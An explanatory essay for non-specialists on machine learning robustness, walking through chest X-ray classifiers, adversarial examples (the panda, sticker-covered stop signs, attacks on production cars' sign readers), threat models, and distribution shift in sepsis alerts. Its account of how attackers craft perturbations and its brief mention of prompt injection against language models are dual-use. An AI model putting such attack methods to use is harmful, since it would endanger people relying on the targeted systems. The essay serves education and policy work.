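# Explaining machine learning robustness, adversarial examples and distribution shift to lawyers, engineers, regulators and policymakers

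## What does it mean for a machine learning system to be robust, and who needs to know?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe a general pattern in which models are impressively accurate under training conditions but fail in real settings, sometimes in ways nobody expected. Robustness is the degree to which a stated kind of performance holds up under a stated kind of change. Much of the research on it concerns two kinds of failure. In one, someone deliberately alters an input so that a model gets it wrong, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In the other, the cases a model handles in use differ from the ones it learned from, which is called distribution shift.

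Lawyers, engineers, regulators and legislators have to make decisions about these failures, but few of them have studied the field. Learning a few ideas can help them a great deal, and a program that reads chest X-rays illustrates nearly all of those ideas.

### From training to a test score

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, built such a program from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each image has labels for 14 possible findings, including pneumonia. During training, a computer runs the images through a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, compares the output with the labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next output closer to the labels. The trained function, called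 the model, takes an X-ray and produces a score for each finding.

A function with that many adjustable numbers can partly memorise its examples, so success on those examples proves little. The researchers therefore split the collection by patient. They trained the model on 76,491 images and used another 13,795, the validation set, to choose between versions of it. The remaining 21,834 formed the held-out test set, all from patients whose images were not used in training. The researchers also used the validation set to fix a threshold for each finding, the score above which the program raises a flag. The threshold is part of the AI system, meaning the whole product around a model, with its sensors, software and human operators. Because it is outside the trained function, someone can change it without retraining anything.

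On the test set, the model averaged 0.847 for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the finding than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring would average 0.5, and perfect ranking would score 1.

The training and test images came from the same hospital, and so from the same training distribution, meaning the kinds of cases that supplied the training data and how often each kind occurs. That distribution includes the patients' ages and illnesses, the scanners, and even the way local doctors word their reports, since software extracted the NIH labels from those reports. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, explain that a test error is a good estimate of future error if future cases follow the same distribution as the cases so far.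 The score of 0.847 is therefore evidence only about performance on cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. It is also an average, and performance can differ between groups of patients. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, found that models tend to do worse among patients whose clinical history already made the finding likely.

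An older experiment showed how much that condition can matter. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two institutions and 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana. The likely reason is that the model could use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the joint test set. A network could also tell from the image alone which of the two hospitals it came from, more than 99.9% of the time. The held-out test could not expose the shortcut because its images came from the same two hospitals.

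Zech and colleagues checked this explanation by assembling sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was spread across the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at those two hospitals, but when they differed tenfold, its score at the two hospitals rose and the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The evidence is limited because the Indiana collection held only 39 pneumonia images, which leaves the 0.815 uncertain (anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885). Models that they trained on one hospital alone also did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital. Scores do not always fall at a new hospital, but they often do. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven model designs on each of four large public collections and found that performance fell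 substantially when they tested the models on the other collections. Equipment, patients and reporting habits all vary between institutions, as *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) notes, and a model can come to rely on any of them.

### An unfinished sentence

Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is a relation between things that somebody has to name, so a model cannot simply be robust. Their definition has four parts. The target is whatever must stay stable, usually the model's performance in use. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the mix of patients. The domain is the range of changes that count, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. Writing about technical standards in *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) express the core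 of this as two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and insist that the answers depend on where the system operates. A claim that a model is robust therefore needs to specify which performance must hold, against which changes, in which setting, and with how much loss.

The X-ray model shows why every blank matters. Chapagai and colleagues applied it, with its NIH thresholds, to X-rays from Stanford Hospital in California and two hospitals in Hanoi.

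| Which performance | Which setting | At NIH | At the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of patients (AUROC), average of eight findings | Stanford | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| Ranking of patients (AUROC), average of ten findings | Hanoi | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| Share of enlarged hearts flagged | Stanford | 0.409 | 0.136 |
| Share of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) flagged | Stanford | 0.424 | 0.008 |

Readers will conclude from the first row that this model is robust to a change of hospital, and from the last row that it is useless for oedema at Stanford, where it flagged about one of the 121 X-rays that showed the condition. Both conclusions are right, even though they concern the same model and the same images, because ranking requires only that sick patients score above healthy ones. If all the scores fall together at a new hospital, the order stays the same, but almost nobody reaches a threshold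 that was right for the old one. Chapagai and colleagues recommend a correspondingly modest remedy, which is to re-tune the thresholds on a local sample before use.

Performance rose in the Hanoi row, but the researchers suspect that cleaner labels explain the rise, since five radiologists agreed on each Hanoi label while software produced the NIH labels. Labeling methods often differ between hospitals, so a change in measured performance may partly reflect the labels.

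The same measurement can pass or fail a model, depending on the tolerance. The average ranking at Stanford fell by 0.033, so a buyer who accepts a loss of 0.05 would pass the model, while one who accepts only 0.02 would reject it. Freiesleben and Grote expect the tolerance to be much tighter for a tool that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers. That seems right, but no formula gives the number, so somebody has to choose it.

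Robustness also depends on the kind of change a system faces. *CheXternal* (2021) tested eight chest X-ray models on two kinds of unfamiliar image. On smartphone photographs of X-rays, all eight lost performance, and three did significantly worse than radiologists. On X-rays from an outside source, none did significantly worse than radiologists, and five did better. Chest X-ray classifiers are also vulnerable to deliberately altered images, as *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) recounts, and a good result at a second hospital is no evidence that a classifier can withstand them. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of the same general type of network, used to detect disease in medical images. One team tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of attack, while the other took a tuberculosis classifier from Chinese to American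 X-rays. Both teams could report a finding about "robustness", but a reader could learn nothing from either finding about the risk the other team studied.

Robustness is still a concern with newer and more general models. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, applied 40 kinds of alteration to medical images of eight types. When models answered questions about the images, the specialised medical models lost under 20% of their performance, while Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose Google model since superseded, lost 54%. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) also found that models with similar leaderboard scores performed differently under stress tests.

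*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives a reason to distrust promises of robustness that don't state the range of conditions they cover. One international technical report, according to Tamponi and colleagues, sets no such range and describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". Suppose a model's answer must never change when a realistic image changes by less than a fixed amount. Suppose also that the model flags one X-ray but not another, and that the first can be morphed into the second through a series of realistic images, each step smaller than that amount. Because the model flags the first image, it must also flag the second, then the third, and so on to the last. But it does not flag the last, so it fails the requirement. Only a model that gives every image the same answer can meet it.

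The argument assumes that such a series of realistic images exists. Hornischer considers this plausible but does not prove it, and his main theorem uses other assumptions instead. The argument is also about answers, whereas the technical report refers to performance. The two can differ, because near the border between sick and healthy a changed answer may well be correct. Still, it is fairly clear that a requirement must either let the permitted range vary from case to case or be stated in terms of probabilities.

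A robust system is also not necessarily a good one. The X-ray model flagged only 42% of oedema cases at NIH, where its training data came from. Had it flagged 42% at Stanford as well, it would have been perfectly robust on that measure and would still have missed more than half the patients with oedema. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, treat good performance on cases like the training cases as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It is safer for readers outside the field to ask separately how well the system performs and how much of that performance survives the change.

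### Who has to finish it

Suppose a hospital buys this model from a vendor that advertises it as "robust across hospitals". The staff don't adjust the thresholds, and the model fails to flag patients with oedema.

A lawyer has to assign responsibility for that, or preferably will have already done so in the contract. The vendor set the thresholds using data from NIH patients, and the hospital switched the system on without testing it locally. Much may depend on which of them had committed to checking how the system performed at this hospital, and the three words in the brochure don't establish that.

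The engineer decides earlier whether to accept the design. That decision requires numbers in the four blanks, such as the largest permitted drop in the share of oedema cases flagged, measured on a stated quantity of local X-rays. Engineers from other industries may expect firmer assurance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that control theory lets the builders of aircraft and cars validate systems with an extremely low chance of failure, and that nobody can yet produce similar guarantees for modern machine learning. The engineer therefore has evidence only about the conditions that someone thought to test.

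A regulator checks a claim that another party wrote, and in this case a real result supports the brochure, an average ranking score of 0.824 at an outside hospital. To catch the problem, the regulator has to ask for the measurements the vendor left out, starting with performance at the threshold the hospital will use.

A legislator has the least information of the four, because a statute also covers products that do not exist yet. No single tolerance suits both X-ray readers and credit scoring, but legislators can decide who must state the performance, the changes, the setting and the tolerance. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness in high-risk systems and leaves most of the detail to technical standards.

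Explainers exist for these readers. Ben Braiek and Khomh's chapter is a primer for the technically trained. For policymakers, CSET began a series called *Key Concepts in AI Safety* in 2021, with an overview and separate briefs on robustness and adversarial examples, interpretability, specification and the measurement of uncertainty. The briefs are short, free of equations and built on everyday examples, as is typical of the genre. The overview describes robustness as a guarantee that a system keeps operating "within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings". This works as a first orientation but is too brief to copy into a bill, because it doesn't specify which limits are safe or which unfamiliar settings are covered.

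CSET's brief on robustness explains the limits of training with the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is given a picture of a fish. The classifier cannot label the fish correctly because it has never encountered one. The example makes such failures seem a little too easy to predict, since anyone can see that a fish is neither a cat nor a dog. CSET does add that people cannot always intuit which inputs will be meaningfully different for a model. The Stanford images, for instance, look like any other chest X-rays to a layperson.

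## How can adversarial examples be explained without mathematics or alarm?

The X-rays from Stanford differed from the training images by accident, but an attacker can cause the same kind of failure on purpose by working out which changes affect a model most and making them. The changes can be too small for a person to notice. Many people first learned of this idea from two demonstrations, one using a panda and the other a stop sign, and both are easy to misunderstand.

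### Small pushes in the same direction

An image model has thousands of inputs, one for the brightness of each pixel. Slightly changing one pixel hardly affects the model's score, but slightly changing every pixel can affect it a great deal if all the changes move the score in the same direction. An attacker who knows whether brightening each pixel raises or lowers the score can brighten some pixels and darken others so that the effects add up. Random noise also changes every pixel, but about half of its changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out.

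Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs from a medical image by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and classifies the image as diseased if the total is above zero. One patient's image has a total of −0.5, so the model classifies it as healthy. An attacker then raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other input by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, to the total. Together, the 10,000 changes add 1.0, so the total rises to +0.5 and the model classifies the image as diseased.

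If the direction of each move is random, the result resembles 10,000 coin tosses, where heads and tails typically differ by about 100. A surplus of 100 moves in one direction shifts the total by 100 × 0.0001, or 0.01, so the total stays near −0.5 and the answer doesn't change. The attacker's change shifts the total about a hundred times as far as random noise of the same size. A model can therefore pass a test with random noise and still be easy to attack. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, from tenfold with 100 inputs to a thousandfold with a million.

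Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on a model that actually is a weighted sum, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong. When they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction for the model, it got 99% wrong, although people can still read such digits. Attack images also fooled a more complex network 89.4% of the time. Adding random noise of the same size to its training images barely changed that figure (86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise), while training on attack images cut it to 17.9%.

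Neural networks, the layered models behind most image and language systems, are not simple sums. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost like sums when the input changes only slightly, because designers build them that way to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this along the straight line from an image to its attacked version. The networks departed further from a simple sum along that line than in a random direction, which contradicts the argument. However, *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single step in the worst direction produces adversarial examples even in layered networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

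The sum is still a sound way to explain why a directed change works better than a random one. It leaves out the bends, and the fact that a network's worst direction can differ from one image to the next. It also doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Anyone who uses it should call it a simplified case.

### The definition in symbols

Formally, the attacker looks for the allowed change that maximises the model's error:

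maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ in Δ

| Symbol | In words | For the chest X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| x | The original input | One patient's X-ray |
| y | The correct answer | "Oedema present" |
| θ | The model's adjustable numbers, fixed once training ends | The same |
| δ | The attacker's change | An amount added to or taken from each pixel |
| Δ | All the changes the attacker may make | For example, no pixel moves by more than one shade of grey |
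| loss | A number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer | Large if a patient with oedema gets a low score |

Mądry's lecture slides, *Machine Learning*, show the attack beside the formula for training. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss, a measure of its error, small, while the attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Both use the same calculation, which shows whether slightly increasing a given number, such as a parameter or a pixel value, would raise or lower the loss.

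The definition does not require the change to be invisible. Somebody has to choose Δ, which corresponds to what Freiesleben and Grote call the domain. It could contain rotations of the image, or stickers on part of an object. The attack may also fail. If even the worst change in Δ leaves the answer correct, the model is robust to those changes on that image.

### The panda

Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, would misclassify it. They calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then changed each value in that direction by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network's answer changed. In Mądry's slides, a network labels a photograph of a pig "pig" with 91% confidence and an altered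 copy "airliner" with 99%.

The experiment showed that a tiny change can alter a good network's answer and that a single quick calculation can find such a change. It did not show that random specks will have the same effect. The added pattern is easy to mistake for random static, but Mądry's slides label it "noise (NOT random)". The experiment also did not show that a stranger could do this to a product in use, because the researchers had access to the network's internals and changed the numbers in the image file directly, without using a camera. The 99% confidence score is also misleading, because it is only another output of the model and the attack raised it while producing the wrong label.

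### The stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) fooled a classifier by putting black and white stickers that resemble graffiti on a real stop sign, rather than by editing an image file. They searched for a sticker pattern that would work across many views of the sign and that a printer could reproduce. They photographed the sign from 15 positions up to 40 feet away, and their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. Then they filmed it with a smartphone on a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames they sampled.

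The researchers tested the stickers on a classifier they had built themselves, with full access to its internals. No self-driving car took part, although people who hear about this often assume that the stickers made one run a stop sign. The researchers also cropped each image by hand before the classifier processed it. When they used rougher, partly random crops, the share of images labelled as a 45 mph limit fell to an average of 70%, though the classifier got 90% wrong in total.

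A car also has to find the sign in a street scene before it can read it, using a program called a detector. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors on the same images and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their attack did fool a detector.

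Tests on commercial cars have had mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) covers more systems and finds that published attacks can work every time against certain functions of certain products but don't carry over well to others, so overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have recognised, so fooling the camera for a few frames may not fool the system.

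A more recent test, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), reports 97% success in making a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign appear on the displays of production cars. The researchers drove past the attack ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. Telling an audience that nobody has fooled a real car would now be wrong, but showing a wrong symbol on a dashboard is still far from causing a crash.

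### What a real attacker would do

Even where stickers work, an attacker may not need them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down. That takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle. Designers must already allow for missing signs, since signs also blow over in the wind. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case.

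The attackers found in practice have much more freedom over the input. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or add a large border, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer can write a message from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything in front of the camera.

Gilmer and colleagues therefore want researchers to begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want one particular error, such as "speed limit 45", or accept any error. The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the model's internals (a white-box attack) to only being able to submit inputs and read the answers (a black-box attack), perhaps a limited number of times.

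An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues shows that how well a defence works depends heavily on what the attacker can do. The best available defence for a model that read handwritten digits had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. When the researchers ignored that limit and changed the background pixels freely, leaving the digit readable, the defence failed every time. They also tried drawing a single random line across the image, which required no knowledge of the model, and typically found an error within about six tries.

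Researchers began focusing on tiny changes partly for convenience. Goodfellow meant them as a simplified problem that would be easy to score, and hoped the solutions would carry over to harder ones. In a note to his joint paper with Gilmer, he defends such work as basic research that may later help security.

### What the small changes reveal

Defending against attackers is only one reason to study these failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) observes that an adversary can often reduce a model to random guessing, even on tasks where the model normally outperforms people. This suggests that models and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) identifies part of that difference.

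In one experiment, researchers took a standard collection of labelled photographs and altered each one very slightly, so that an ordinary model would put it in another class. A photograph of a dog, for instance, still looked like a dog to a person, but the model classified it as a cat. The researchers then changed each label to match the model's mistake, so the dog was labelled "cat". To a human, the new collection looks entirely mislabelled. They trained a fresh model on it and tested that model on normal photographs with correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless, the new model would have learned nothing useful from them. But it did well, with 78% accuracy at telling dogs from cats according to Mądry's slides, compared with 50% for guessing.

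Only the alterations connected the pictures with their new labels, so they must have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because they predict the right answer in ordinary images but a small deliberate change can reverse them. Standard training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can perceive it. In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the patterns that an attack-resistant model used. A new model trained on these images in the ordinary way was fairly resistant too.

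Non-robust features still help a model classify new images from the same source, as the hospital shortcut did in the pneumonia model, so a model that uses them scores higher on an ordinary held-out test.

Non-robust features may not be the whole explanation, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one trained model. None of this makes an invisible attack more likely in practice, so Gilmer's criticism still holds as a point about security.

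### Images and language models now

The panda, the stickers and the argument over tiny changes all date from the 2010s, but researchers have not solved the underlying problem. *Position* (2025, revised 2026) judges that progress has been slow even on small changes to images, and that weak testing of defences has often held it back. Researchers are also still studying physical attacks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that these usually need much larger changes than digital attacks, because the changes have to work despite the limits of a camera. That is another reason not to describe altered road signs as invisible attacks.

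For language models, *Position* argues, the problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. A picture of a panda or a stop sign has one correct label, and researchers can set a clear limit on how much an attacker may change the pixels. A general-purpose chatbot has no single task, so there is often no single correct answer, and its users can type whatever they like, so there is no obvious limit to set on the input. Attackers can also plant instructions in documents that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection.

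### Possible attacks and likely ones

People who accept this evidence can still disagree about how much it matters. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that an attacker with moderate resources can probably exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task. For example, researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games, so great skill had not made the program robust. The article grants that most software has flaws too, but argues that most attackers now cannot exploit a major operating system, while exploiting machine learning is "often alarmingly easy".

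Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, replies in effect that the mere possibility of an attack does not make a system untrustworthy. People can also be fooled, by a convincing liar or a mule dressed up as a zebra, but we still learn things from speech and sight because such tricks are rare in ordinary life. For Vandenburgh, trust in a model depends on whether an attack is sufficiently likely where the model is used. Operators can make an attack less likely by keeping adversaries away from the system. He makes an exception for settings where nobody can secure the inputs and the attackers are sophisticated, such as bot detection on social media.

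Mądry says in his slides that limited access does not give security. This does not contradict Vandenburgh, because the two mean different kinds of access. Mądry is describing a company that hides its model's internals but lets outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs. Outsiders can then search for errors by trial, or build a copy and attack that, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made for one model often fool others. Vandenburgh is describing a system that adversaries cannot reach at all. Mądry recommends this precaution too, since one of his rules is to let only completely trusted people use a model or observe its outputs. A lawyer or regulator who hears that access is "restricted" should ask which kind the vendor means.

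The likelihood of an attack also affects whether a defence is worth having, because defences often make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the defended model was the better choice only if attackers using the specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Vandenburgh's test seems the right one for deciding whether to use a system, but attackers respond to opportunity. A quiet year is weak evidence about the next if somebody publishes an easy, repeatable attack in the meantime. The answer will also differ between products. A hospital can control who touches the files between its scanner and its X-ray program, but a spam filter has to accept messages from the people who want to fool it.

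### An explanation for a lay reader

A short explanation can still cover the attacker's aim, knowledge and means. For software that reads road signs, it might run like this:

> This software combines thousands of small clues from a camera image. Someone who wants it to report a false speed limit can look for a pattern that pushes many of those clues the same way, and then print it. To find the pattern, they need a copy of the software, similar software, or the chance to try many patterns and see what the software reports. They also need to put the pattern where the camera will see it, and it has to work from different distances and angles. Researchers have done this to some production cars, but attacks that work on one system often fail on another. The effects of random specks mostly cancel out, so testing the software on dirty signs doesn't measure how well it resists a deliberate attack.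 Someone who only wants drivers to miss a stop sign can take it down, so the car has to stay safe when a sign is missing or the software misreads it.

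## How can distribution shift be explained to people who do not use statistics?

In distribution shift, a model makes errors because the cases it receives have changed, not because an attacker has searched for inputs it gets wrong. Such errors are common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on outside data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 on the ranking score, AUROC.

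Telling a hospital manager or a judge only that "the data changed" is of little use, because the right response depends on what changed.

### Four changes at a greengrocer's

Suppose a greengrocer photographs avocados and uses a program to label each one ripe or unripe. The program learned from last year's photographs, which staff took from the side.

A new employee moves the camera so that it points down from above. The correct label for any picture is still the same, but the program was not trained on pictures like these. The shop can move the camera back or add pictures taken from above to the training data.

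In winter the supplier sends far fewer ripe avocados. Ripe and unripe fruit look the same as before, but a larger share of the fruit that the program labels ripe is unripe, because there is more unripe fruit to mislabel. The shop can deal with this by requiring a higher score before the program labels an avocado ripe.

Then the shop switches to a variety that stays green when ripe. A picture that used to show an unripe avocado may now show a ripe one, so moving the camera won't help. Somebody has to cut open some of the new fruit, record which were ripe, and retrain the program on the results.

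Finally, staff start putting the fruit the program labels ripe on a table by the door, where customers squeeze it. Squeezing darkens the fruit, which makes the program more likely to label it ripe the next morning. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the program's output changes its later input. More photographs from that table would only record the damage, so the shop has to change what staff do with the labels.

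*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard notation. X is the input, Y is the correct answer, and P is how often something occurs. Distribution shift means that P(X, Y), or how often each combination of input and answer occurs, differs between training and use.

| What changes | In symbols | First remedy to consider |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | P(X) changes, while P(Y given X) stays the same | Restore the old kind of input, or train on the new kind |
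| The frequency of outcomes | P(Y) changes, while P(X given Y) stays the same | Adjust the threshold |
| The relation between input and outcome | P(Y given X) changes | Collect new correct answers and retrain |
| Later inputs, because of the system's own outputs | Any of the above | Change how people use the outputs |

Liu and colleagues also describe reweighting as a way to handle changed inputs. If one kind of case is three times as common in use as in training, the developers count each training example of it three times. This only works if the training data contain some examples of that kind.

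In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) collected many real examples of these changes from medicine. One model in their supplement predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its performance suddenly fell after the hospital switched to new data software that recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Researchers fixed the problem by modifying the data input. A model of heart disease risk became unreliable over the years as more patients took statins, and a data conversion could not have fixed that. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a starker example of a changed relation, in which a model trained on COVID-19 patients from before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk of death afterwards.

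### The same detector in two places

People find it hardest to believe the second kind of shift, where only the frequency of outcomes changes. The easiest way to show it is by counting patients.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the people who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. A specialist clinic, where 20% of patients are ill, uses it. A general practice, where 2% are ill, then buys the same detector. Each tests 1,000 patients.

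| | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 200 | 20 |
| Ill patients with an alarm | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients with an alarm | 80 | 98 |
| All alarms | 260 | 116 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Patients classified correctly | 900 | 900 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The detector is as accurate for ill people and for healthy people as it was before. But the practice has so many healthy patients that a tenth of them outnumber all the ill ones. An auditor who compares only accuracy will find no difference between the two places.

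Whether the detector is still useful depends on what happens after an alarm. If every alarm starts a treatment with serious side effects, more than five in six of the people treated at the practice will be healthy, and the practice should stop using the detector. If an alarm only leads to a cheap second test, it may be acceptable for 16% of alarms to be right. Accuracy can't answer this question, because a program that cleared everybody would be right for 98% of the practice's patients and never find an ill one. It is better to ask how many of the next hundred alarms at this practice will be right, and how many ill people will get no alarm.

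The example assumes that both 90% figures stay fixed, but in real detectors they often change. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis was ten times as common among patients over 69 as among those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). Yet only 14% of alarms were right in the older group, against 23% in the younger group. By the arithmetic above, the older group should have had the higher figure, but the program correctly cleared only 68% of older patients without sepsis, compared with 99% of younger ones. A buyer therefore has to measure both the error rates and the frequency of the disease locally.

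### A sepsis alarm in use

The Boston program is the second version of a model from Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals. Epic released the first version in 2018. It scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hospitals set it to alert staff when the score rose above a chosen level.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, the group it could have helped most. These counts imply that the model was right about roughly 80% of stays, while a program that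 never raised an alert would have been right about 93%.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Much of the gap seems to have a cause other than distribution shift. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal one and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and Singh said that Epic's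 analysis was not wrong but used another definition of onset. A lawyer who treats the case as distribution shift will look for something that changed after the sale, but the more important question is what Epic trained the model to predict.

The same hospital had a clearer shift in April 2020, when it turned the alerts off because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's committee on clinical AI, attribute the excess alerts to COVID-19, which changed who was in hospital and how reliably a fever indicated bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and the total number of daily alerts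 rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

Staff had more alerts to deal with, but we can't tell from these counts whether the model had become less accurate, because Wong, Cao and colleagues did not check which alerts were right. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share. Even correct alerts might not have helped much, since hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

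The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, can be tuned to a hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at all four. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a much larger or smaller share of its cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model performed worse at the two specialist centres, where sepsis was more common. In IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version shows the same pattern across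 nine hospitals, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients.

The way researchers count predictions also affects the scores. In a preprint on the untuned second version, Tuttle and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score in the relevant period, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. The share of alarms that were right fell from 14.5% to about 4%. Both drops came from the counting method rather than a change in the world, so anyone claiming a shift from two published scores should first check that the researchers counted in the same way.

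### When outputs come back as inputs

Feedback loops can make a system look better or worse than it is. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the records more likely to show sepsis and the alert more likely to seem correct. But if a doctor acts on an alert early enough to prevent sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records.

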